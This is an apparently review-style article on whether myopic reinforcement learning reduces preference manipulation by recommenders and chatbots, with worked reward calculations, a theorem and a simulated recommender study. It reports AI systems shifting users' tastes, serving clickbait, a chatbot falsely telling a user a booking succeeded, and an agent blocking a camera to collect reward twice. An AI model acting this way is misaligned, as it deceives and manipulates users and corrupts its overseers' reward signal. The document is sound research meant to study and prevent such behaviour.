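# Experiments comparing preference manipulation by myopic and long-horizon policies

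## Short-sighted and long-horizon training, and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or products a person sees, and it usually learns from what the person clicks. If a news site scores its recommender by clicks, the recommender can raise its score by predicting better what each reader already likes, or by changing readers so that their clicks are easier to win. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call changing readers a form of cheating in a setting like news, because the algorithm alters the task instead of solving it. Some tastes bring in more clicks than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons: a site may hold more content for one taste than for another, and a strong taste for one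 kind of content may produce more engagement than a neutral one.

The same problem arises for a chatbot trained on its users' ratings, and for any system whose score depends on somebody's approval. One proposed protection is short-sighted, or myopic, training, which credits each action only for its immediate result. The system then gets no credit for changing a user's tastes in a way that brings in clicks next month. Recommenders have traditionally worked this way, according to Carroll and colleagues, but training for long-term engagement is becoming more common. Several groups have trained both short-sighted and far-sighted systems, mostly on simulated people, and measured how much manipulation each produced.

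### Policies, horizons and discounting

These experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, and the program takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$. A policy is the rule the program uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one complete run of steps. On the news site, the state includes the reader's tastes, the action is the article at the top of the page, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and an episode could be a month of visits.

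Two numbers settle how far ahead the training looks. The optimization horizon, $H$, is the number of steps of reward that count when training judges an action. The discount factor, $\gamma$, is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward once for every step it lies in the future. A long-horizon policy comes from training that maximizes, at each step,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{k}\,r(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right],$$

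where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the ways the episode could unfold under the policy $\pi$. A myopic policy comes from training that maximizes only

$$r(s_t,a_t).$$

Setting $H=1$ or $\gamma=0$ in the long formula gives the short one, since either choice deletes every term after the first.

In an invented example, a reader clicks on half the gardening articles she sees. At first she clicks on crime stories only 30% of the time, but one crime story is enough to change her taste, after which she clicks on 90% of them. Myopic training produces a policy that recommends gardening, because 0.5 is greater than 0.3. Over an episode of ten steps, gardening brings in 5 clicks on average and crime brings in 0.3 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.4, so training with $H=10$ produces a policy that recommends crime. Even $H=2$ is long enough to favor crime, with 1.2 expected clicks against 1.0 for gardening. If the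 visits have no fixed end, training favors crime whenever $\gamma$ is above one third.

Crime wins because the changed reader supplies the later rewards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this into the notation. They write $\theta_t$ for the person's cognitive state at step $t$, meaning everything that affects her evaluations (preferences, beliefs, emotions), and $R_{\theta_t}$ for the reward that a person in that state gives. A recommender trained on clicks over many steps then maximizes

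$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

The policy's actions affect $\theta_t$, so the sum can grow either because the service improved or because the person judging it changed. The myopic version keeps only the current step's term, which the person scores using her current preferences.

If the only change to the example is that the reader clicks on 60% of crime stories from the start, myopic training also picks crime, and her taste moves just as far. Myopic training removes the reward for changing her taste, but it doesn't stop her taste from changing.

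"Myopic" describes how a policy is trained and doesn't determine how the policy behaves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that a policy trained one step at a time can still act coherently over long stretches, much as language models trained to predict the next token produce whole paragraphs. How short-sighted the training is also depends on what counts as a step. They define a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the policy could take into account. By that definition, a chatbot's entire reply can be one step, which leaves plenty of room for flattery.

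### Preference shift, feedback gaming and tampering

Studies of manipulation measure at least three different things, and the names they use overlap.

Induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants under a policy, measured against some baseline. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers $u_t$ and an item as another list $x$. The product $u_t^{\top}x$ gives the item's value to that user, and a preference shift is a change in $u_t$. A change in who uses the service can look like a preference shift. If a news site drives away its moderate readers, its average reader becomes more extreme although nobody has changed their mind. Krueger and colleagues therefore track the interests of each type of user separately from the mix of types.

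Feedback gaming means getting good feedback by influencing or misleading the person who gives it, whose preferences may not change. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call a user "gameable" if harmful means can get positive feedback from them. In one of their simulated tasks, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool, which the user cannot see, returns an error. Training on the user's ratings produced a chatbot that falsely reported a successful booking. The user wants a ticket both before and after the conversation, but she bases her rating on the false belief that she has one.

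Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. That process includes the function that computes the reward, the feedback that trains this function, and the information that flows into it. They exclude gaming a reward function, where the agent collects unintended reward but leaves the function and its inputs intact. Farquhar and colleagues built a small grid world, involving no human preferences, in which an agent is rewarded for moving a block to a target and a camera watches so that it is rewarded only once. The tampering agent blocks the camera and collects the reward twice.

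Published papers do not always use labels that match these distinctions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a recommender that learned to affect simulated users' content preferences, which is preference shift, although the paper uses the term "tampering". Everitt and colleagues cite the conjecture that social media algorithms affect users' emotions to generate "likes", and say that, if true, this is a case of tampering that is already happening. The false booking could fit their category of corrupted inputs, since the user computes the reward and she has received bad information. It would also count as influence under the 2024 definition by Carroll and colleagues, because $\theta_t$ includes beliefs.

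The quantity an experiment measures matters more than the label given to its result. That quantity may be how far a preference vector moves, how often a policy makes false statements, or how much the measured score differs from the true one. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a finding that myopic training keeps a policy from tampering with a camera is weak evidence that it keeps a policy from changing a reader's tastes.

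### Shift relative to what?

People's tastes change on their own, so showing that a policy shifted them requires a baseline of what those tastes would have been without it.

The simplest baseline is the person's initial preferences, since it requires only a record of the starting point. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider it workable where one expects relatively little change. However, it attributes every change in preferences to the system. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for the unintended side effects of trained agents, raises the same objection to starting-state baselines in general, because they count all natural dynamics as side effects. Carroll and colleagues call the initial-preference baseline "very crude" and add that a system trained on it alone would act to keep its users' tastes static, which is also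 undesirable.

A second choice is to ask what would have happened had the system done nothing. In their 2024 paper Carroll and colleagues assume an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ and say that a policy $\pi$ influences a person if

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)\neq\mathbb{P}(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The comparison is between two distributions of possible histories, because a person left alone could develop in many ways. This comes closest to what most people mean by influence, but it requires simulating the world without intervention and deciding what counts as doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a literal "no operation" can be a poor default, because it leads the measure to ignore any damage that inaction would also cause. For a vehicle, the paper suggests following the road as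 a better default. A recommender has no such obvious default. Showing a blank page is also an intervention, and it sends the reader to another site's recommender.

Random recommendations are an alternative to the blank page. Carroll and colleagues use them to approximate an ideal in which users could see and process all content with no system filtering it. They call the resulting change in preferences the natural preference shift. The word "natural" is too strong, because a random selection still reflects the catalogue, so a site stocked mostly with sport will show mostly sport. In a simulation where users grow more interested in whatever they see, Farquhar and colleagues found that even a random recommender caused some drift.

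Most studies report the shift in people's preferences as a distance, which has no sign, so the choice of baseline can change whether long-horizon or myopic training appears to shift people more. The baseline cancels out of this comparison when the shift is a single signed number. As a made-up example, suppose 20% of a reader's clicks go to cycling at the start. After a year, the figure would be 35% with no recommender, 40% with random recommendations, 50% under a long-horizon policy and 20% under a myopic one.

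| Baseline | Distance of the long-horizon policy (50%) | Distance of the myopic policy (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences (20%) | 30 points | 0 points |
| No recommender (35%) | 15 points | 15 points |
| Random recommendations (40%) | 10 points | 20 points |

The two policies rank in three different orders, depending on the baseline. The myopic policy looks harmless compared with the reader's initial preferences, but it looks worse than the long-horizon policy if one thinks she was already on her way to discovering bicycles.

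### An incentive can exist without showing up

If an experiment finds no shift, that could mean that causing one would not have improved the system's performance, or that the system failed to learn how. Krueger and colleagues define terms that distinguish these cases. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner performs the behaviour, and hidden if it is present but not revealed.

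In the gardening example, the incentive to promote crime stories exists however the engineers train the system, because crime stories bring in more clicks over ten visits. Myopic training tries to hide this incentive from the system. Long-horizon training reveals it, but the system may still not pursue it, because the link between today's article and next month's clicks may be too weak to learn from the data, or the system may learn some easier improvement instead.

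A null result from a myopic policy supports myopia only if the learner was capable enough to manipulate. In their news simulation, Krueger and colleagues added a slower selection process around ordinary training, which can reveal an incentive that the inner training hides. The added process was associated with more shift in users than ordinary training only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level it was associated with less shift, so testing only the weaker learners would have led to the opposite conclusion.

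*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the camera experiment. MONA combines myopic training with non-myopic approval, in which an overseer judges now how useful an action will be later. The extension replaced the overseer with a learned model. The hacking did not return in this pilot, but the main limitation was under-optimization. The agent had barely learned its task, so the result is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

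One remedy is to use an environment so simple that any revealed incentive should be easy to see. In one such environment, which Krueger and colleagues call a unit test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, and giving up half a point now earns a full point at the next step. With $\gamma=0$ the agent should always refuse that trade, so if it regularly accepts, it is showing an incentive that was meant to stay hidden. The other remedy is to train a long-horizon learner in the same environment. If that learner doesn't manipulate either, finding no manipulation by the myopic learner shows very little.

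A positive result, in which preferences shift under a policy, does not prove that training rewarded the shift, because preferences can also change as a by-product of good service. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an incentive to change preferences from creating an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removal because it leaves people free to be persuaded by good arguments.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

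To attribute a difference in manipulation to the horizon, an experiment should change only the horizon. Both policies should be tested on the same users, with the same starting tastes and the same rules for how those tastes respond. The reward for each event, the kind and amount of training data, the algorithm, and the available actions should also match. Using matched random seeds helps reduce chance differences between runs. The experiment should also measure both policies over the same length of time. A policy trained on single steps can still be run for a hundred steps, and slow effects appear only in long runs.

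Carroll and colleagues come close to this pattern by training their myopic and long-horizon recommenders with the same algorithm, PPO, on the same population of simulated users. MONA's results are harder to interpret because its full method both shortens the horizon and adds the overseer's approval to the reward. If only the myopic agent receives that approval, a comparison with ordinary training cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

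The long-horizon policy may also learn less than the myopic one on the same training budget, because credit for a distant reward is noisier than credit for an immediate one. It could then appear not to manipulate only because it is less capable. It helps to report how well each policy does its task and to compare shift at similar levels of performance, as Krueger and colleagues do when they plot shift against accuracy.

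None of these controls addresses how the simulated users were designed. Researchers write the rule for how the users' tastes change, and if that rule makes one taste yield far more reward than the others, a competent long-horizon learner will find it. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting will have this property. Their comparison can show how much worse the long horizon is where manipulation increases reward, but it doesn't measure how often that happens outside the simulator.

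## What theory predicts when the horizon changes

A longer horizon created an incentive to change the gardening reader's taste. It can also remove the incentive for some manipulation, because the resulting loss of later clicks starts to count. Carroll and colleagues (2024) built a model that covers both cases.

### A person whose reward function changes

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. The model replaces it with a family of them:

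$$\langle \mathcal S,\Theta,\mathcal A,\mathcal T,R_\theta\rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, each with its own $R_\theta$. The transition function $\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state. One action can therefore change both what happens next and how the person will score it.

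The test for influence is still the comparison with inaction. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person by that test. If even one optimal policy lets her develop as she would under inaction, the objective creates no such incentive, because a system could get the top score without influencing her.

The definition covers side effects. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If its random actions happen to change people, the system has an incentive for influence under this definition, even though its reward doesn't depend on people. Other researchers use "incentive" only when changing the person is a means to the reward, and part of the dispute over myopia comes from this difference.

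In the paper's main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state.

Over one step, leaving Bob alone earns 10 and exposing him to conspiracies earns −100. Over two steps the totals are 20 and 0. Over three steps they are 30 and 100, so exposure becomes optimal at $H=3$, and its advantage grows by 90 with each further step. Myopic training protects Bob here only if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, a myopic policy keeps feeding him conspiracies, because that earns 100 while inaction earns −100, and this prevents the recovery that inaction would have allowed.

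The mathematics of incentives for influence predicts what a policy will do, but it doesn't determine whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who dislikes being nudged to exercise when she is tired on the sofa but welcomes the nudges once she is energized.

### What a longer horizon changes

Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening the horizon, and a given kind of influence may be subject to any combination of them.

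A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Teaching someone a complex concept or wearing down an opinion may take many steps. If influence takes $N$ steps, a system cannot carry it out in a training episode shorter than $N$, so the system cannot discover it during training. This argument treats the horizon as the length of the episode, so it doesn't cover a recommender trained with $\gamma=0$ on month-long histories.

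Slow influence also becomes worthwhile with a longer horizon. Exposing Bob yields 110 less reward at the first step than leaving him alone, and two steps are too few to recover the loss. The same applies to a recommender that has to show a reader several articles she dislikes before she develops a taste for them.

The remaining effect works against manipulation, because a system with a longer horizon takes later losses into account. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline raises engagement now but disillusions the user with the recommendations, which lowers engagement later. A system that looks one step ahead serves clickbait to every user who still trusts it. A system that replans at every step and looks at least two steps ahead serves news instead.

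At a given horizon, a kind of influence is impossible, possible but suboptimal, or optimal. Carroll and colleagues expect many kinds to move through these stages in order as the horizon grows, but clickbait starts out optimal and becomes suboptimal. They also construct a case in which influence is optimal only at intermediate horizons. Leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Over five steps, influence totals 4 and inaction totals 5. Over six, influence totals 10 and inaction 6. Influence stays ahead through $H=15$, where it totals 19 against 15, and falls behind at $H=16$, where it totals 15 against 16.

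An experiment that compared only $H=1$ with $H=20$ in that environment should find no deliberate influence from either policy, although $H=10$ would produce it. The paper also gives an artificial example in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such long sequences of reversals occur in practice, but a single reversal is enough to make a two-point comparison misleading.

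### Why a long enough horizon can guarantee influence

Theorem 1 in the paper gives a condition under which a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive for influence. It applies to a simple class of environments:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and every action has a certain outcome.
- The person has two possible cognitive states, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$, and starts in $\theta_{\text{old}}$.
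- Only a particular influence action, taken in a state the system can reach, moves her to $\theta_{\text{new}}$, and she can never go back.

Let $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ be the average reward per step that a policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from world state $s$ and cognitive state $\theta$:

$$\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)=\lim_{h\to\infty}\frac1h\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

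Write $s'$ for the state of the world just after the influence action, and $\Pi_{\text{old}}$ for the set of policies that never change the person. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_{\text{new}})-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_{\text{old}}}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_{\text{old}})>\varepsilon.$$

Then, for every sufficiently large $H$, every policy that maximizes the total reward influences the person.

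The proof uses a policy that goes straight to the state where influence is possible, changes the person, and then follows $\pi$. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost, $C$, may be large but doesn't grow with $H$. Afterwards the policy earns, on average, over $\varepsilon$ more reward per step than any policy that leaves the person alone. Its lead after $H$ steps is therefore at least roughly $\varepsilon H-C$, which is positive once $H$ exceeds $C/\varepsilon$. The averages exist because a fixed policy in a finite, deterministic environment eventually repeats a cycle. Only finitely many fixed policies leave the person alone, so a single horizon is long enough to beat them all.

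The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the changed person yields more reward per step indefinitely. It doesn't apply if people tire of their new taste, or if the service can find equally rewarding items for the old one. It also gives no general figure for the required horizon, which could be longer than any training run. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for an incentive to influence someone. Bob can recover, so the theorem doesn't cover him, but the arithmetic still gives an incentive to influence him from the third step onwards.

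The extra reward doesn't have to reflect anything the person wants. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts her in a state where she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But over two steps, influencing her once and then leaving her alone earns 25, while leaving her alone throughout earns 10. Long-horizon training rewards moving her into a state where she scores both actions higher, because it adds the scores from the two states as if they were on one scale.

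### One change of discount factor, two opposite results

An invented example shows how changing the horizon can remove one problem and create another. Plain items give a reward of 1 at every step. Influence gives 0 once and 2 at every later step. Clickbait gives 1.5 once and 0.5 at every later step. Influence and clickbait each change the user permanently, and either change rules out the other.

With no fixed end and a discount factor $\gamma$, the three totals are

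$$V_{\text{plain}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{influence}}=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad V_{\text{clickbait}}=1.5+\frac{0.5\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying each discounted return by $1-\gamma$ gives $1$ for plain items, $2\gamma$ for influence and $1.5-\gamma$ for clickbait. Influence therefore beats plain items when $\gamma>0.5$, clickbait beats them when $\gamma<0.5$, and all three are equal at $\gamma=0.5$.

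A fixed horizon gives the same pattern if the system makes its choice at the first step. Plain items then earn $H$, influence earns $2(H-1)$, and clickbait earns $1+0.5H$. These totals match the discounted ones when $H=1/(1-\gamma)$.

| Discount factor | Matching horizon | Plain items | Influence | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1.5** |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 3 | **4** | 2.5 |
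| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | **18** | 6 |

If an engineer sees clickbait at $\gamma=0$ and raises $\gamma$ to 0.9, the clickbait will disappear, but the new policy will change users' tastes instead. Lowering $\gamma$ again will bring the clickbait back.

The two thresholds coincide because of the numbers in the example. More generally, suppose that influence costs $c$ once and gains $g$ per step afterwards, compared with plain items, while clickbait gains $b$ once and loses $\ell$ per step afterwards. Influence beats plain items when

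$$\gamma>\frac{c}{c+g},$$

and clickbait beats them when

$$\gamma<\frac{b}{b+\ell}.$$

For the gardening reader, $c=0.2$ and $g=0.4$, which gives the threshold of one third. If influence in the present example yielded 1.5 per step instead of 2, its threshold would rise to two thirds, and plain items would do better than either kind of manipulation for any $\gamma$ between one half and two thirds. If it yielded 3 per step, its threshold would fall to one third, and at least one kind of manipulation would do better than plain items at every value of $\gamma$. A safe range of $\gamma$ may therefore exist, but finding it requires knowing the rewards from each kind of influence in advance.

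With a fixed horizon, a system that can choose when to serve clickbait can save it for the last step, where it does no harm to the score because no later steps remain. Serving plain items until then and finishing with clickbait earns $H+0.5$, which beats serving only plain items at every horizon. Influence overtakes this plan at $H=3$, earning 4 against 3.5. In the paper's clickbait example, the optimal policy for fixed-length episodes likewise serves news until the final step and then switches to clickbait.

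The result changes again if the service runs indefinitely and the system replans at every step, looking $H$ steps ahead. With $H=2$, its best plan is always to serve a plain item now and clickbait next. It makes the same plan at each new step, so it serves plain items forever. With $H=1$ it serves clickbait immediately, and with $H=3$ it influences the user immediately. The outcome for "horizon 2" therefore depends on whether the system replans at every step, so experiments need to report that too.

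### The disagreement over myopia

Before this model, researchers had reached seemingly incompatible conclusions. Krueger and colleagues argued that myopic learners have no incentive to shift their own data because a shift can only improve future performance. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) described a recommender that has such an incentive despite making only one decision. It chooses between political and apolitical posts, the posts affect the user's opinion, and the posts and opinion together determine the clicks. Farquhar and colleagues analyze the same structure, in which a single action changes a user's preferences and the changed preferences affect the reward. In their causal diagrams, such a path makes a control incentive possible.

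Both positions hold, because they describe different steps. An earlier preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), specifies that the recommender maximizes clicks over some time window, so the opinion changes after the single decision but before the clicks arrive. Krueger and colleagues assume that the reward arrives before the shift can affect it. A news site fits their assumption if it scores each recommendation by the immediate click, and the preprint's if it uses the reader's activity over the following week. In both cases, training uses one reward per decision.

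Clickbait poses a different problem for myopia, because users click before they become disillusioned and the system gains nothing from their disillusionment. Users end up equally disillusioned however we define an incentive, but the definition determines whether a myopic recommender has an incentive to disillusion them. It has none under the narrower definition that Everitt and colleagues use. Carroll and colleagues do count an incentive, because every optimal one-step policy disillusions users.

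Farquhar and colleagues argue that removing the incentive to control someone's preferences makes a system safe only if the preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare something stable to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, but describe proving stability as an open challenge. A user's trust in a news feed looks much less stable, since ordinary attempts to win clicks can wear it away.

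The case for longer horizons came from industry. In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2019) propose using reinforcement learning to optimize long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Chen from the same year on YouTube, which tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and report that the test was successful. That result fits the third effect but is not evidence about slower kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues also describe a hypothetical recommender in which a longer horizon removes clickbait but lets the system learn how to form addictive habits in users.

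Training can also start to optimize for the long term without anyone lengthening the stated horizon. Suppose a video site predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each recommendation it could make, then shows the video with the highest prediction. Each choice looks myopic because the system maximizes a single predicted number, but session length also depends on the system's later recommendations. Each time engineers retrain the system on data from its latest version, its predictions reflect those later recommendations, and the new predictions change what it recommends.

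Carroll and colleagues point out that this cycle has the same form as policy improvement, a standard reinforcement learning procedure that alternates between estimating long-run reward and choosing the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are accurate enough, it converges to the optimal long-horizon policy. A deployed system may never get there, because estimates are often poor and users change for other reasons. Still, they suggest treating the longest horizon in a system's metrics as its effective horizon. By that standard, a recommender trained on session length would be a poor example of a myopic one.

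### Predictions for experiments

If changing users' preferences lowers reward at first but raises it later, a long-horizon policy should shift preferences more than a myopic one. The difference should disappear when the experimenter removes the later gain and leaves the rest of the simulator unchanged. If it persists, something other than the incentive to change users is causing it.

We can also use the payoffs to predict the value of $\gamma$ at which behaviour should change. In an environment like the worked example with clickbait removed, an optimal learner should leave users alone at $\gamma=0.4$ and influence them at $\gamma=0.6$. Real learners are not optimal, so the switch may happen at a higher $\gamma$ or look gradual, but a learner that regularly influences users far below the threshold would count against this explanation. Testing several values of $\gamma$ would also detect influence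 that is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons.

When the immediate payoff is high and the damage comes later, the ranking should reverse, with the myopic policy doing more harm. Some recommender simulators include clickbait that works this way. If an environment contains both kinds of influence, researchers need to measure them separately, because a single measure of preference shift could stay the same while a longer horizon replaces one kind with the other.

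The timing of the reward should matter even if $\gamma$ stays at 0. A policy rewarded at the click can't increase its reward by changing the user first, but one rewarded at the end of a session may be able to. Repeatedly retraining the session-rewarded policy on its own data should move it towards the long-horizon result, provided that its predictions are accurate. In episodes of fixed length, a policy whose inputs indicate how many steps remain should show clickbait only near the end, where an average over the whole episode could easily hide it.

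## A recommender simulation that trained both kinds of policy

In a 2022 recommender study, Carroll and colleagues tested the prediction that a longer horizon shifts users' preferences further when the changed users yield more reward. They simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see, then trained recommenders on them with $\gamma=0$ and with $\gamma=0.99$. They also tested a remedy that penalizes a recommender for moving its users away from a baseline, without changing the horizon.

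### Tastes as points on a circle

This simulator represents each item of content and each user's taste as an angle on a circle. The corresponding vectors, $x$ for the item and $u_t$ for the taste, have length 1, so the engagement value $u_t^{\top}x$ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item 90° away and −1 for an item on the opposite side. The available content is spread evenly around the circle.

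At each step the recommender shows a slate, which here means a mixture of content, such as mostly items near 120° with fewer items further away. The user has to choose one item. Her probability of choosing item $x$ from slate $s_t$ is

$$\mathbb{P}(x_t=x\mid s_t,u_t)\propto\mathbb{P}(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta_c x^{\top}u_t}.$$

The user is more likely to choose an item if it has a larger share of the slate or if she values it more. The parameter $\beta_c$ sets how consistently she chooses what she likes. At $\beta_c=0$ she picks at random from the slate, and when $\beta_c$ is very high she almost always picks the item closest to her preferences.

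The incentive to manipulate comes from this parameter. Carroll and colleagues made $\beta_c$ depend on the user's current taste, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. A system scored on engagement does better with a user at 270° only because her choices are less random. Under the choice rule, a user who sees an even mix of all content averages an engagement of about 0.45 per choice at 80° and about 0.86 at 270°. The gap narrows if the recommender centres a slate with a standard deviation of 60° exactly on the user's taste, which gives averages of about 0.74 and 0.89.

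### Why the simulated tastes move

The rule for how tastes change comes from an economics paper, *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), which models people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview judges the life it would lead to partly by her present standards and partly by the standards she would hold after adopting it.

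Carroll and colleagues replaced worldviews with tastes and added expectations about the feed. After each slate, the user expects future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one. The simulator cubes each item's share of the slate and rescales the results to sum to 1, so if a slate had only two items, with shares of 60% and 40%, she would expect about 77% and 23%. She then gives each possible next taste $u'$ the value

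$$V(u')=\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,x^{\top}u_t+(1-\lambda)\,x^{\top}u'\right],$$

where $x$ is the item she expects to choose next. Tastes with a higher value are more likely to become her next taste, but the draw is random.

The parameter $\lambda$ is 0.9 in the experiments. Carroll and colleagues call it "mindset flexibility", but a higher value makes the user less flexible, because it puts more weight on the user's current taste. The same is true in the proofs by Bernheim and colleagues, where $\lambda$ multiplies the utility judged by the current worldview.

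She would choose different things with a different taste, so the expected item must depend on $u'$. If it didn't, the first term would be the same for every candidate taste and couldn't restrain her. The 2022 paper's formula doesn't show this dependence, but the economic model includes it. So does the trade-off that Carroll and colleagues describe in words, between keeping engagement high under current preferences and moving to more "convenient" ones.

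Convenient tastes are those that lead to high engagement, so users drift towards the two peaks even when nobody pushes them. The cohort's tastes start centred on 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°. That centre is 50° from the lower peak, at 80°, and 140° from the higher one, at 270°. Under the random recommender, which in this simulator shows an even mix of everything at each step, tastes stay fairly diffuse and drift mostly towards 80°. This drift is the study's natural preference shift.

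Within each step, the user makes her choice before her taste changes, so any shift under the myopic policy is a side effect.

### The training runs

Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy through limited updates. Each recommender could choose among only six slates, centred on different parts of the circle, each with a standard deviation of 60°. Both used a small network with memory, so they could respond to the history of the interaction. The myopic and long-horizon set-ups differed only in $\gamma$.

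Both recommenders also received inputs that no real recommender gets, namely running estimates of the user's initial taste, her current taste and the taste she would have had under random recommendations. In the main runs, the researchers computed these estimates from the simulator's true rules. They added the estimates to speed up training and note that doing so does not change which policy is optimal. But it makes that policy easier to find, which matters for a study of whether a learner will act on an incentive.

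The paper doesn't give the length of the episodes used to train and test the recommenders. They must have had at least eight steps, because each choice yields at most 1 unit of engagement and the long-horizon policy averaged 7.49 per episode. The study's logged data consist of ten-step histories. If the episodes were also ten steps long, the discount factor $\gamma=0.99$ gave the last step 91% of the weight of the first, so training came close to maximizing undiscounted total engagement.

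### How far each policy moved users

To measure the shift, Carroll and colleagues take the items that a user chose under a policy and score them twice, by the preferences she had developed under that policy and by the preferences she would have had in a baseline. Their distance is the difference between the two scores, summed over the episode:

$$D=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{base}}\right].$$

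The two scores are equal if the policy left her taste at the baseline, and the distance between them is large if it gave her a taste for things her baseline self would dislike. The paper reports the scores, and subtracting one from the other gives the distance.

| Unpenalized policies | Myopic | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choices scored by current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Same choices scored by initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
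| Same choices scored by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 |
| Distance from initial preferences | 3.72 | 7.57 |
| Distance from natural preferences | 3.70 | 8.58 |

The long-horizon policy got 31% more engagement than the myopic policy and shifted users' tastes about twice as far. The items users ended up choosing had an average value of zero by their original tastes and a negative average value by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. An item's value is negative when it points away from a user's tastes. For example, a user at 130° values an item at 270° at −0.77, and a user who has drifted naturally to 80° values it at −0.98.

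Plots of the users' tastes over time show that the long-horizon policy concentrated the cohort in one region, away from where it began. The myopic policy had the same type of effect, but much weaker. Both policies pushed users towards 270°, against the natural drift. Myopic training reduced the shift by about half on this measure.

Carroll and colleagues do not isolate the reason for the myopic shift. One possibility is that the recommender serves whichever narrow slate best fits the user today, she comes to expect similar content, and her taste settles near the centre of that slate. If the centre is slightly past 130°, her taste can shift further in the next round. Rerunning the myopic policy with the six slates moved a few degrees would test this explanation. If it is right, the direction of the drift should depend on where the slates are.

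The figure of one half also depends on how the distance is defined. Suppose a user's taste moves from 0° to 90° and the recommender serves her items at 45°. Her old and new tastes value those items equally, so the distance is zero although her taste has moved a quarter of the way around the circle. The distance also grows when users choose more consistently, because consistent users score higher by their current taste. Dividing each distance by the policy's engagement partly corrects for this. The myopic policy's distance is 65% of its engagement on either baseline, against 101% (initial preferences) and 115% (natural preferences) for the long-horizon policy. By this calculation, the myopic policy moved users roughly 60% as far as the long-horizon policy did.

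A distance of zero is also too strict a standard for "no influence". The simulator draws a user's next taste at random, so the same user can drift differently on two runs with the same random recommender. Her choices on one run will usually suit her taste on that run better than her taste on the other, so even the random recommender should have a positive distance from itself, though the paper doesn't report it. Some of the myopic policy's 3.70 is probably this chance variation, but chance alone would not explain why the cohort moved against its natural drift.

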